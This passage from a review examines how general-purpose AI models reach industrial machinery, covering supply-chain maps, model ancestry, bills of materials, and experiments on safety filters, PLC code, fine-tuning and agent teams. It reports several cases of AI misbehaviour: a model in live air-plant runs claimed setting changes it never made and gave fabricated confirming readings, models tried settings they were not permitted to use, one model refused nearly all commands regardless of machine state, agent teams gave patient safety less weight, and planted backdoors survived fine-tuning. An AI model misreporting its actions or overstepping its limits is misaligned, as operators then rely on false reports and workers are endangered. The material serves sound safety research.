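5. The language model then labels each relationship by type (such as investment or supply of a service), direction, status and subject.

By the end of October 2026 the dataset covered more than 13,000 documents. Merging different spellings and subsidiaries reduced 15,406 names to about 9,700 organisations. For most of the analysis, Cen and colleagues dropped any organisation that appeared in fewer than three rows, which left 4,520.

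To check the language model's work, they compared a random sample of 50 relationships with the original pages. Forty-five were correct on every point checked, and one described a completed investment as proposed. The other four could not be verified, for example because the page had disappeared. One error in the 46 that could be verified is a good result, although a sample this small cannot rule out a true error rate of about one in ten. The check covers only relationships that the program found, so it gives no estimate of how many it missed.

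### Concentration and chokepoints

Cen and colleagues measured concentration by counting relationships between companies. One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's share of the total. Ten equal companies would each have a share of 0.1, so the index would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, in this case ten.

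| Part of the network | Companies | Share of relationships held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |

The method probably exaggerates some of this concentration, because a program that searches for the same 36 names every month will find many relationships involving them. But it also counts a billion-dollar investment the same as a small supply agreement, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which suggests the opposite.

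One study looked for chokepoints by using an algorithm to sort organisations into clusters with many connections in common, then counting each organisation's connections to other clusters. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA had 165 and the runner-up, AMD, had 48.

A company with many connections is a chokepoint only if its customers lack a good substitute, and counting connections does not show whether they do. A shop with paid access to one developer's model could perhaps switch to another developer's in an afternoon, but it would have to repeat its tests on the lathe. The concentration figures make it more plausible that many factories depend on the same few models and could fail together. Estimating that risk would require knowing how many plants run the same version of a model for the same job, which press releases rarely mention.

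### Manufacturers and arms makers in the data

Cen and colleagues use very large manufacturers as examples. The South Korean chip maker SK hynix uses NVIDIA software to build digital copies of its factories, and plans to use more of it to improve how autonomous robots move around the factories. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI and agreed to explore using AI models in its products and operations. Neither description makes clear whether a language model can change machine settings.

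Defence appears mainly as a market for model developers. Only 91 organisations have a relationship that the program labelled defence-related, and the best connected are Anthropic, OpenAI, the US military, the software company Palantir and Mistral AI. By comparison, CISA puts the US defence industrial base at more than 100,000 companies. Many of those may not use general-purpose models, but a list of 91 organisations cannot show how many do.

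The program can also label relationships as being about manufacturing or robotics. Cen and colleagues published rankings for 22 of their 117 subject labels, but not for these two.

### Why small integrators are missing

Suppose the 12-person integrator in Saxony installs its chat interface without problems. The contract is private, and neither the integrator nor the shop has a press office. If the integrator's website advertises "an AI assistant for your lathe" without naming the model, a search for the model's developer won't find the site. The site is probably in German, while Cen and colleagues searched in English from a location in San Francisco.

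Their keywords are also suited to finding deals between two organisations, so they can miss an integrator that downloads an open-weight model without making a deal that anyone would announce.

Even if a local newspaper wrote about the project and the program found the article, the integrator would drop out of the main analysis. The language model reads each page twice, so a relationship mentioned on only one page produces at most two rows, and the filter requires three. The filter is a sensible way to remove names that the language model invented or garbled, but it also removes firms that have been in the news only once. The unfiltered rows remain in the public dataset.

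Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that adding more starting organisations would only require changing the search settings. Starting from automation companies and machine builders would probably reveal many more industrial relationships. This approach would work best for companies the size of ABB, which announce their partnerships. Finding the small integrators would require a survey, a register, or access to the customer lists of the firms that sell them controllers.

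The omissions matter for safety because they are systematic. A company large enough to appear in the news is more likely to employ functional-safety engineers, so researchers who studied only the firms on the map would probably get too favourable a picture of how industry tests its models.

### Family trees of models

Some researchers map models rather than companies. People who post a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can name the model it started from, and researchers can use these statements to build family trees. *HuggingGraph* (2025) maps the links between models and datasets on the site. If someone finds a flaw in one model, such a map can help locate others that may share it.

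This is useful for safety, but the trees depend on what uploaders choose to declare. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied nearly two million models on the site and found that models tend to have shorter documentation and more permissive licences than the models they derive from. These licence changes often breach the original terms. An integrator could therefore download a descendant of Llama 3.1 without seeing Meta's rule against using the model to operate heavy machinery.

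The trees also end at the last public model. The integrator never published its fine-tuned model, so that model would be missing even if every uploader on Hugging Face were honest.

#### Model Maps

Fine-tuning is only one way in which a model can inherit something from another. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, propose a standard way of recording a model's whole ancestry. Each model, dataset, benchmark, website or online AI service is a point on the map, and each arrow shows how one influenced another. They distinguish 13 kinds of influence, in four groups:

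- Data: a dataset may contain material from another, or a model may train on it or take a test based on it.
- Preparing data: a model may write, label or filter the data, or remove inappropriate material from it.
- Training: a new model may start from an older one's weights, learn from its ratings, or learn to imitate its answers.
- Use: a finished model may call on another for part of a task, rely on it to check its output, or have it grade the results.

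These less obvious links can pass faults from one model to another. Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's technical report that an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3, and then repeated them. Other researchers planted hidden flaws in Qwen and Llama models, and the flaws remained after fine-tuning.

Hong and colleagues mapped 15 families of models by hand. They recorded 1,161 separate items and 2,778 links between them, and traced some influences nine steps back. The map for one family, OLMo 3, has 681 items and 1,357 links, a large share of the total. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and methods in unusual detail. The size of a map may therefore reflect how much the developer disclosed, and a model with a shorter recorded ancestry is not necessarily simpler or safer.

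Model maps could help an integrator that wants one model to check another's pressure settings. Two models from different companies may look independent even though both learned from answers written by the same older model. If a map showed this common ancestor, the integrator would have good reason to doubt the second model's check. A map showing no common ancestor would be weaker evidence that the check is reliable, because developers leave many influences undisclosed and unrelated models can still make the same mistakes. The integrator would have to test both models on the same difficult requests to see whether they fail on the same ones.

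### What developers disclose about use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores.

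The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall probably reflects a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The scores for what happens after release vary widely by subject:

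| Subject | Average score | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for downstream users | 75% | Recommended protections against attacks, guidance on responsible use |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% | Who may use the model, for what, and how the developer enforces the rules |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | Reporting of flaws, security incidents and misuse |
| Impact | 29% | Which products, businesses and governments use the model |
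| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |

Developers publish rules for their customers much more readily than information about what customers do. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all publish the weights of popular models, scored zero on usage data. Some of this may be secrecy, but a developer of open weights cannot observe what happens on a computer in someone else's factory. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack key information about how customers use their models.

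Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the developer knows much. The rule is a reasonable way to reward honesty, and integrators benefit from learning where the developer's information stops, but this kind of disclosure doesn't help the developer find a dangerous lathe.

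Two other results matter to anyone building a model into a machine. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their own was derived from. Six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral AI and xAI) had published no policy on how they number and retire versions. All 13 published a change log, but this helps an integrator only if it includes the change that affects the integrator's machine.

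### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a list of the models, datasets and software inside an AI product. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to find out whether their products contain a program with a newly discovered security flaw. The integrator's list for the machining cell might look like this:

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original model | Open-weight, 8 billion parameters, version 2.1, with developer, licence and download address |
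| Original training data | About 15 trillion tokens, sources not disclosed |
| Fine-tuning data | Cell manuals, two years of alarm records and the shop's machining notes, including restricted notes on shell bodies |
| Fine-tuned model | Integrator's version 3, with date and file fingerprint |
| Software that runs the model | Product name and version |
| Connection to the PLC | OPC UA software library, name and version |
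| Standing instructions | Version 7, with file fingerprint |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, even slightly, the code no longer matches. The shop could use it to confirm that the model on the computer is the one the integrator tested.

Companies could have used the list to answer several questions that came up under other rules. An exporter could have seen that the training data included shell notes, and an arms manufacturer could have checked for a DeepSeek model. If someone discovered a security flaw in the OPC UA library, the integrator could have found out within minutes which customers had the library.

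Two common formats for component lists are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, and CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since 2023. Software can read lists in either format, but using one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Governments have mostly asked for lists of ordinary software. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to keep a software bill of materials covering at least the components they use directly. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of learned weights must be listed. Manufacturers must show the list to the authorities on request but need not give it to customers. The Act excludes products made exclusively for defence, but the chat interface is not such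 a product.

G7 cybersecurity agencies published a joint paper in 2025 on bills of materials for AI. Like the guidance from CISA and its partners, it creates no legal duty. In 2024 the US Army considered requiring AI bills of materials from its suppliers, but turned to a shorter summary card after companies objected.

#### What the list cannot reveal

Every entry in the integrator's list could be correct and the model could still get "the usual pressure for the thin ones" wrong, because a list of components does not describe how the model behaves. Many developers cannot or will not describe their training data well enough for anyone to predict that behaviour from it. The integrator could attach its test results, but someone would have to judge whether the tests covered the right pressures and parts.

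The list is also weak evidence about a model on someone else's server. The entry would give a product name and perhaps a version number, but the integrator would have no file to fingerprint. If the host changed the model, compressed it to save money or added its own instructions, the answers could change while the entry stayed the same. The integrator could catch some of these changes without the host's help by repeating a fixed set of test requests every morning.

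Mistakes and false statements upstream are harder to deal with. If an anonymous account fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and posts it as original work, the integrator will copy that false origin into its list in good faith. A fingerprint proves that the file has not changed since the download, but not where the model came from. This is a practical problem for the Pentagon's suppliers, since many American firms now use Chinese open-weight models. Comparing the weights with those of known models can sometimes expose a copy, but a small machine shop is unlikely to know how to do this.

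### Tracing a fault to the lathe

Suppose the developer of the open-weight model finds that version 2.1 often confuses bar with pounds per square inch. One bar is about 14.5 pounds per square inch, so a clamp meant to close at 40 bar might close at less than 3 bar.

The developer can publish a warning, and a family tree can show which public models descend from version 2.1. An integrator that keeps a bill of materials can see that it used the model and call the shops that bought the interface. In a good case, a shop could switch the interface off the same day. Without the list, the integrator might not remember which version it downloaded two years earlier. Even an incomplete record is valuable for this purpose, and it costs far less than retesting every machine.

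The weak point is the step from the developer to the integrator. The developer has no list of everyone who downloaded the weights, and Cen and colleagues would not have found the integrator either. Cobbe and colleagues' accountability horizon also applies in this direction. A voluntary mailing list for people who build the model into machinery would solve much of the problem for firms that joined it. A duty to register would reach more firms, but would also burden thousands of harmless uses.

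Once the warning arrives, the integrator still has to find out whether the lathe is dangerous. Fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse. The PLC may reject pressures below 10 bar, or the interface may always show the unit and ask the worker to confirm it. None of this appears in a family tree or a list of components, so the integrator has to type in requests and measure how the clamp responds.

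The maps also don't show how common such dangers are. To calculate an accident rate, researchers need the number of accidents and the number of machines on which a model can change a setting, and nobody has the second number. If ten accidents were reported next year, the rate could be one machine in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

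## Controlled experiments on models connected to industrial equipment

Researchers can measure how often a given model makes a particular mistake even without accident rates, because in an experiment they choose both the request and the condition of the machine. Most experiments so far used simulated equipment or no equipment, and many used models small enough to run on a shop's own computer. The results are reasonable evidence about the models a 12-person integrator might install, but weaker evidence about the best models available in December 2026.

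### One command, two machine states

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) shows with an example that a safety filter can fail for lack of information, however well it reasons. A worker using a PLC's chat window enters the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a sensor that detects when something interrupts a protective beam. The machine may run if the beam is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but if a hand is in the way, the interlock rule requires a speed of zero.

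In their proof, a filter f reads only the command c. The correct answer is "allow" in state s₁, when the beam is clear, and "deny" in state s₂, when the beam is interrupted. The filter receives the same c in both states, so it returns the same answer f(c) and is wrong in one of them. Answering at random does not improve the average. If the filter allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of right answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is.

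This holds for a model of any size and for the invented machining cell, where no filter on the worker's words can catch a pressure that is wrong for the clamped part unless the words identify that part.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested how much it helps to give models the missing information. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair had one command and two machine states, one in which the command was safe and one in which it was unsafe. In 12 pairs, the states differed in only one value. For example, the command to open an inlet valve is safe when the tank is 50% full and unsafe when it is 96% full. Four open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters judged every case from the text alone, then with the machine's rules added, and then with both the rules and the current state. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer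 counted. A model got credit for a pair only if it allowed the safe case and refused the unsafe one.

| Model | Pairs correct, text only | With rules | With rules and state | Raw accuracy with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 96% |

The three successes without state were luck, since the model had received identical text for both halves of the pair and its repeated answers disagreed. To check the successes with state, Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states within each pair. Mistral 24B's answers reversed correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen's in 11, Mistral 7B's in four and Llama's in one. The first three models were therefore responding to the values themselves, although the swap cannot distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

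Raw accuracy in the last column is the share of correct answers over 50 cases, including 20 from outside the pairs. Llama scores higher than Mistral 7B on this measure, although it solved no pairs. It refused 94% of the commands, and refusing every command would score 66% because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe. From text alone, Mistral 24B refused everything and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. This 32-point gap reflects only the mix of cases and would reverse with 33 safe and 17 unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe cases equally, is 50% for both Mistral models.

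Llama's tendency to refuse regardless of the equipment's state may be part of a wider pattern. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety and found that they seldom changed a verdict when given context that differed from their prior view.

A conventional program that applied the rules to the state values got all 15 pairs right. This was almost guaranteed, because the same rules had defined the correct answers, but it suggests a sensible division of work. The language model turns the worker's sentence into a proposed setting, and ordinary software checks the machine's state and decides whether to allow the setting. The spray-coating machine described earlier had no such check between its model and its controller. Ready-made content filters are no substitute. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands that broke an interlock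 rule. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless.

Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands, chose the states and constructed most of the rules. Only the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. They ran none of the commands on real or simulated equipment. With only 15 pairs, even a model that got them all right could, at 95% confidence, fail on up to about 18% of similar pairs (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05).

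*GuardianBench* (2026), a test for models that control robots, keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. A model that reacted only to alarming words might do well on such a test but would solve none of Taukoor and colleagues' pairs, which keep the instruction fixed and change the machine's state. Changing the state is more informative for a shop where the typical request is innocent but comes at the wrong moment.

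### Checking a proposed action against the plant

Industrial advice is usually more complicated than a single command. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, start from the observation that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. It might recognise a cooling failure in a reactor, for example, but rely on a suspect flow measurement or propose something it has no authority to do. ADMITBench requires each recommendation as a structured record, which software compares with a description of the plant at five gates:

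1. Is the record complete and valid?
2. Does the evidence exist, and does it match the plant's current state?
3. Does the record address the relevant hazard?
4. Do the procedures and the system's authority permit the action?
5. Would the predicted physical consequences stay within limits?

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so a good explanation cannot make up for a forbidden action. Holding, verifying or handing the decision to a person can all be correct answers.

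Misra and colleagues published the framework in August 2026. It includes descriptions of two plants, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, but no results for any model. They warn that an incomplete or wrong plant description produces misleading verdicts and that passing does not certify safety. For the machining cell, someone would have to write down the minimum clamping pressure for every part.

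Two of the same researchers then tested the gates in a simulated chemical plant (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026, *OperAItor*). They introduced 20 combinations of faults, such as failed pumps and lost cooling, and let a language model respond with supervisory actions such as starting a standby pump. Eleven independent safety functions stayed active throughout. The plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios without intervention, compared with five to eight when it received validated actions from GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B.

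The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gives the most useful comparison. Across 20 scenarios, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked the model's proposals, seven times when the first four gates checked them, and 15 times when a second call to the same model judged them. The two extra stops compared with no checking are too few to show that self-checking does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that two calls to the same model may make the same errors, as the theory of common-cause failure would predict.

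Stopping a plant is expensive but usually safe, so these results measure usefulness more than danger. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, no single action available to the model would have kept the plant running.

#### Live commands to an air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let models change settings on a real PLC-controlled plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber at a Korean research institute. Ordinary software checked whether each command changed a permitted setting, kept the value within a set range, and stayed under a limit on the size of changes. It also checked whether a person had recently changed something. In 12 of 14 live runs, the model brought the temperature or dew point into the target band.

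The software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of these named a setting that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim deliberately withheld the limits and the name of the permitted setting, so the model had to learn them from refusals, and the result is not an ordinary error rate. The refusals do show that a model may try any setting that seems connected to its goal, so a list of permitted settings is useful even when the model appears competent.

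The software did not catch a second problem. In at least four runs, the model reported changes it had not made. In one, it reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without issuing a command, and for four of them it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. At the machining cell, a worker who read a false report that the clamp was now at 40 bar might start the spindle. The interface should therefore always display the pressure reported by the PLC, even if it also shows the model's account.

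### Control programs written by models

Engineers can test a control program written by an AI model before using it to run a machine, and two benchmarks from October 2026 show how much the results depend on the kind of test.

In each scan, a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 301 programming tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language. They ran each generated program beside a hidden reference program and compared every output after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly. When GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each task, 97% of its programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly.

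Some errors were brief. In one case, a program gave wrong outputs for two scans before a reset made them match the reference again. On a machine, such an error might have no effect, or it might release a part. For five models, a test that checked only the final scan would have missed 98 of 157 failures.

Chen and colleagues did not formally prove safety properties, such as that the spindle can never turn while the door is open. Matching the reference is good evidence that a program does what its author intended, but the reference itself could be unsafe.

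Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected the generated programs to simulated machines and scored task success and safety violations separately. Their opening example is a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift goes up without the part. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each tried under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases. GPT-5.5 made three independent attempts at each task, without tools or feedback:

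| Difficulty | Task succeeded | Safety violation, motion control | Safety violation, material handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one basic function | 84% | 2% | 0% |
| Medium: several functions of one job | 84% | 7% | 2% |
| Hard: separate jobs that share equipment | 25% | 65% | 32% |

The hard tasks were solvable, since the reference programs completed all 473 cases without a violation. A program could finish its task but break a safety rule. Almost all of GPT-5.5's programs passed an initial check of their format and connections, yet 37% of the cases run with those programs ended in failure, a violation or both.

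Kim and colleagues also adapted four published methods that add planning, compilers or verification to the model, and found no consistent improvement. One program passed formal checks but got stuck because it waited for the receiving device to confirm that it had a part before releasing the part to it. The properties used in the checks came from the same automated process as the code and contained the same misunderstanding. A formal proof shows only that a program meets the stated requirement, so someone independent of that process needs to write the requirement.

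ABB's evaluation of Spec2Control is hard to compare with these experiments because, according to Kim and colleagues, it did not report results for program execution or safety violations. Kim and colleagues did not compare their own simulation with measurements from physical machines, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and deformation, which determine whether a clamp holds.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

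Integrators can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, even on harmless data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data, typically 1,600 examples per version. They gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

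The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the training data. In the main experiment, Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions that were fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. Maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, initially refused to explain how to rob a bank. It gave a plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on maths problems. Adjusting all of a model's weights weakened refusals more than training a small added set.

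*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that two small models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on the same maths problems. The two experiments used different procedures and tests, so an integrator cannot assume that technical data is harmless and has to test the model with the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues also examined why refusals weaken. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal signals, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using signals from the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions. In signals from the start of the answer, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, and had moved further in versions that complied more. The models'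 signals still carried information about whether a request was harmful, but that information had less effect on the answer.

Refusals lost during fine-tuning could plausibly be restored. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to add the original model's refusal signal back into the fine-tuned weights. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that methods designed to stop models forgetting earlier training also preserve refusals during fine-tuning.

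For the machining cell, the integrator's manuals and alarm records might resemble Alpaca if someone rewrote them as questions and answers. Training on them would most likely make a model more willing to explain how to defeat a door interlock, though none of these experiments tested that. Refusals already gave little protection. When Taukoor and colleagues used Mistral 7B to translate commands into controller changes, it proposed an action for 83 of 87 requests to bypass a protection, and for 66 when it was also instructed to refuse unsafe actions. Refusals also don't help with the cell's main hazard, because a request for "the usual pressure" doesn't sound harmful.

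### Teams of agents

Some industrial software splits work among several AI agents, with one planning, another writing code and another checking it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether such teams act as safely as one agent running the same model. In one task, the agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

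A team of AI agents, made up of one project manager and eight programmers, gave safety less weight than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models and five points or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other four models. The teams also wrote consulting proposals that were less ethical with one older model, but the gaps with most of the others were small.

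Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often, and when they found a harm, they tried to fix it less often. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the news task much less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write a safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system.

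The finding probably carries over best to teams of agents that write PLC programs, which are also software built in modules. Even that is uncertain, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and chose tasks in which safety and business goals conflicted. The finding carries over less well to the companies in a supply chain. Widder and Nafus heard similar reasoning from human engineers, but companies have contracts, liability and separate premises, while the agents shared one folder. The remedy also depended on a power that no company around the machining cell has. The integrator, for example, can change the interface but not the original model's training or the arms manufacturer's inspection.

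### Stronger models and working machines

None of these experiments included the strongest models of December 2026, and model size does not affect every result equally. The proof about text-only filters applies to all models, but skill scores can improve quickly. GPT-4o completed about 9% of PLCWorld's easy cases, compared with 84% for the newer GPT-5.5. A current leading model would probably solve most or all of Taukoor and colleagues' 15 pairs if given the machine's state. In Joo and Kim's live runs, 24% to 68% of factual claims by the open-weight GLM-5.2 lacked support in what it had just read, compared with 4% to 19% for the closed model gpt-5.6-sol.

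In Joo and Kim's tests with recorded plant data, a model with 9 billion parameters and a written description of the plant scored higher than a model with about 750 billion parameters and no description.

Safety behaviour is harder to predict from model size. Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals less in Qwen3 32B than in Qwen3 8B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines a different problem, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on other tasks too. That effect grew with model size and was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. An integrator that moves to a larger model therefore needs to repeat its safety tests, even if the larger model is more capable.

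Machines in use present difficulties that the experiments mostly left out. Taukoor and colleagues gave their models complete, correct and current state values, but a real sensor can stick or report late. Someone can also reach through a light curtain between the check and the movement. An interlock wired to the machine handles that case because it keeps monitoring after the command is sent.

The mix of requests would also be different in a factory. When given the machine's state, Mistral 24B wrongly allowed one of 33 unsafe commands and wrongly refused one of 17 safe ones. If those rates held in a factory where one command in 100 was unsafe, then out of 10,000 commands the model would stop about 97 of the 100 unsafe ones but also refuse about 580 safe ones. About six in seven refusals would be mistakes. Workers with a batch to finish might soon look for a way around the filter, but none of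 these experiments tested how workers respond to one.

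## Evidence from factories, warehouses and arms plants

There is little public evidence about machines in daily use, which is what we would need to learn how often workers ask for something dangerous and whether they work around a filter that keeps refusing them. Companies announce pilots with success rates, and statistical offices count firms that use AI of any kind. These sources establish that general-purpose models now move some industrial equipment and sometimes make mistakes, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people the models have injured, if any.

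### How many firms use these models

Each year, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys roughly 150,000 firms with at least ten employees. In 2025, 20% of EU firms of that size used some form of AI, up from 13.5% in 2024. The survey's definition of AI includes image recognition and older kinds of machine learning. In 2024, only 5.4% used AI to generate written or spoken language. That measure is closer to the use of general-purpose models, but it still includes office tasks such as drafting sales emails. Manufacturers used AI less than the average firm.

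The US Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, long asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. When the bureau broadened the question to any business function, the figure rose to around 17%, so the measured level of adoption depends heavily on the wording.

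Neither office asks whether a model can change a machine's settings, or whether anyone tested it on that machine first. The share of manufacturers with a model connected to a controller must be lower than the share using AI at all, but it could be a fraction of one percent or several percent. Integrators are even harder to count because industry classifications spread them across software firms, engineering consultancies and machinery installers. Software vendors and consultancies publish higher adoption figures, often from surveys of their own customers, and these are a poor guide to adoption at a 12-person integrator.

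### A spray-coating machine that takes spoken requests

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* describes a spray-coating machine in which a robot arm moves a nozzle along a bundle of wires to coat it with polymer. A worker speaks a request, usually in German, and one model turns the speech into text. An open-weight Qwen model with 8 billion parameters then decides what to change. If the worker asks to start the process at 20% higher speed, the model writes the new speed into the PLC and starts the coating sequence.

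Each setting has a stored minimum and maximum that the model can read, but the developers do not report whether the PLC rejects values outside that range. They describe no approval step, though they say safety levels or human approval could be added. They also do not report the model's error rate on this machine or indicate that the machine makes parts for sale.

In a test on a Siemens controller, five other models each received 50 typed commands. Two open-weight models carried out 90% of the commands correctly, and three versions of GPT-5 carried out 96% to 98%. The most common mistake was omitting a minus sign. For example, when told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 increased it by 10.

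On a lathe, a request to slow the spindle would then speed it up, and many chucks grip less firmly as they spin faster. Simply limiting the spindle to a permitted range would usually miss this error, because the wrong speed is usually within that range too. Asking the worker to confirm "increase from 1,200 to 1,210" would give them a chance to catch it. GPT-5 mini did ask for confirmation once, which may have been the best of the 250 answers for a machine that can hurt someone. The developers counted this as its only failure because they were measuring whether models carried out commands directly.

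Four of the five models, including models from both OpenAI and Alibaba, failed on the same command, if GPT-5 mini's question counts as a failure. It was one of the ten hardest commands, which each changed all four settings at once. Each model failed on only one to five of the 50 commands, so independent errors would rarely coincide like this. If an integrator used one of these models to check another, the check would be least useful on the commands most likely to cause errors.

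GPT-5 Chat wrote the test commands and the developers reviewed them, so the wording may be tidier than what a tired worker says beside a noisy machine. The test also left out speech recognition, which adds another source of error. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents another research design in which a language model turns a worker's request into commands for equipment on the shop floor. Such designs show that connecting a language model to equipment is technically easy, which is one reason to expect small integrators to do it.

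### Humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz

Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and an instruction and control a robot's movements directly. Google DeepMind announced one on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable model of this type.

Google DeepMind, Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik tested AI-controlled humanoid robots on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, succeeding 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The project is a proof of concept. Mercedes-Benz had earlier set up its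 Berlin-Marienfelde site to pilot Apollo robots for jobs such as carrying components, according to WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul*.

The same failure rate can describe a robot that needs constant attention or one that a worker checks a few times a day, depending on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a robot handles one bracket every 30 seconds, or 900 in a shift of seven and a half hours. If 4% of brackets go wrong, the robot fails 36 times per shift, or about once every 12 minutes. If an attempt is instead a container of ten brackets, all of which must be correct, the robot gets about four of its 90 containers wrong per shift.

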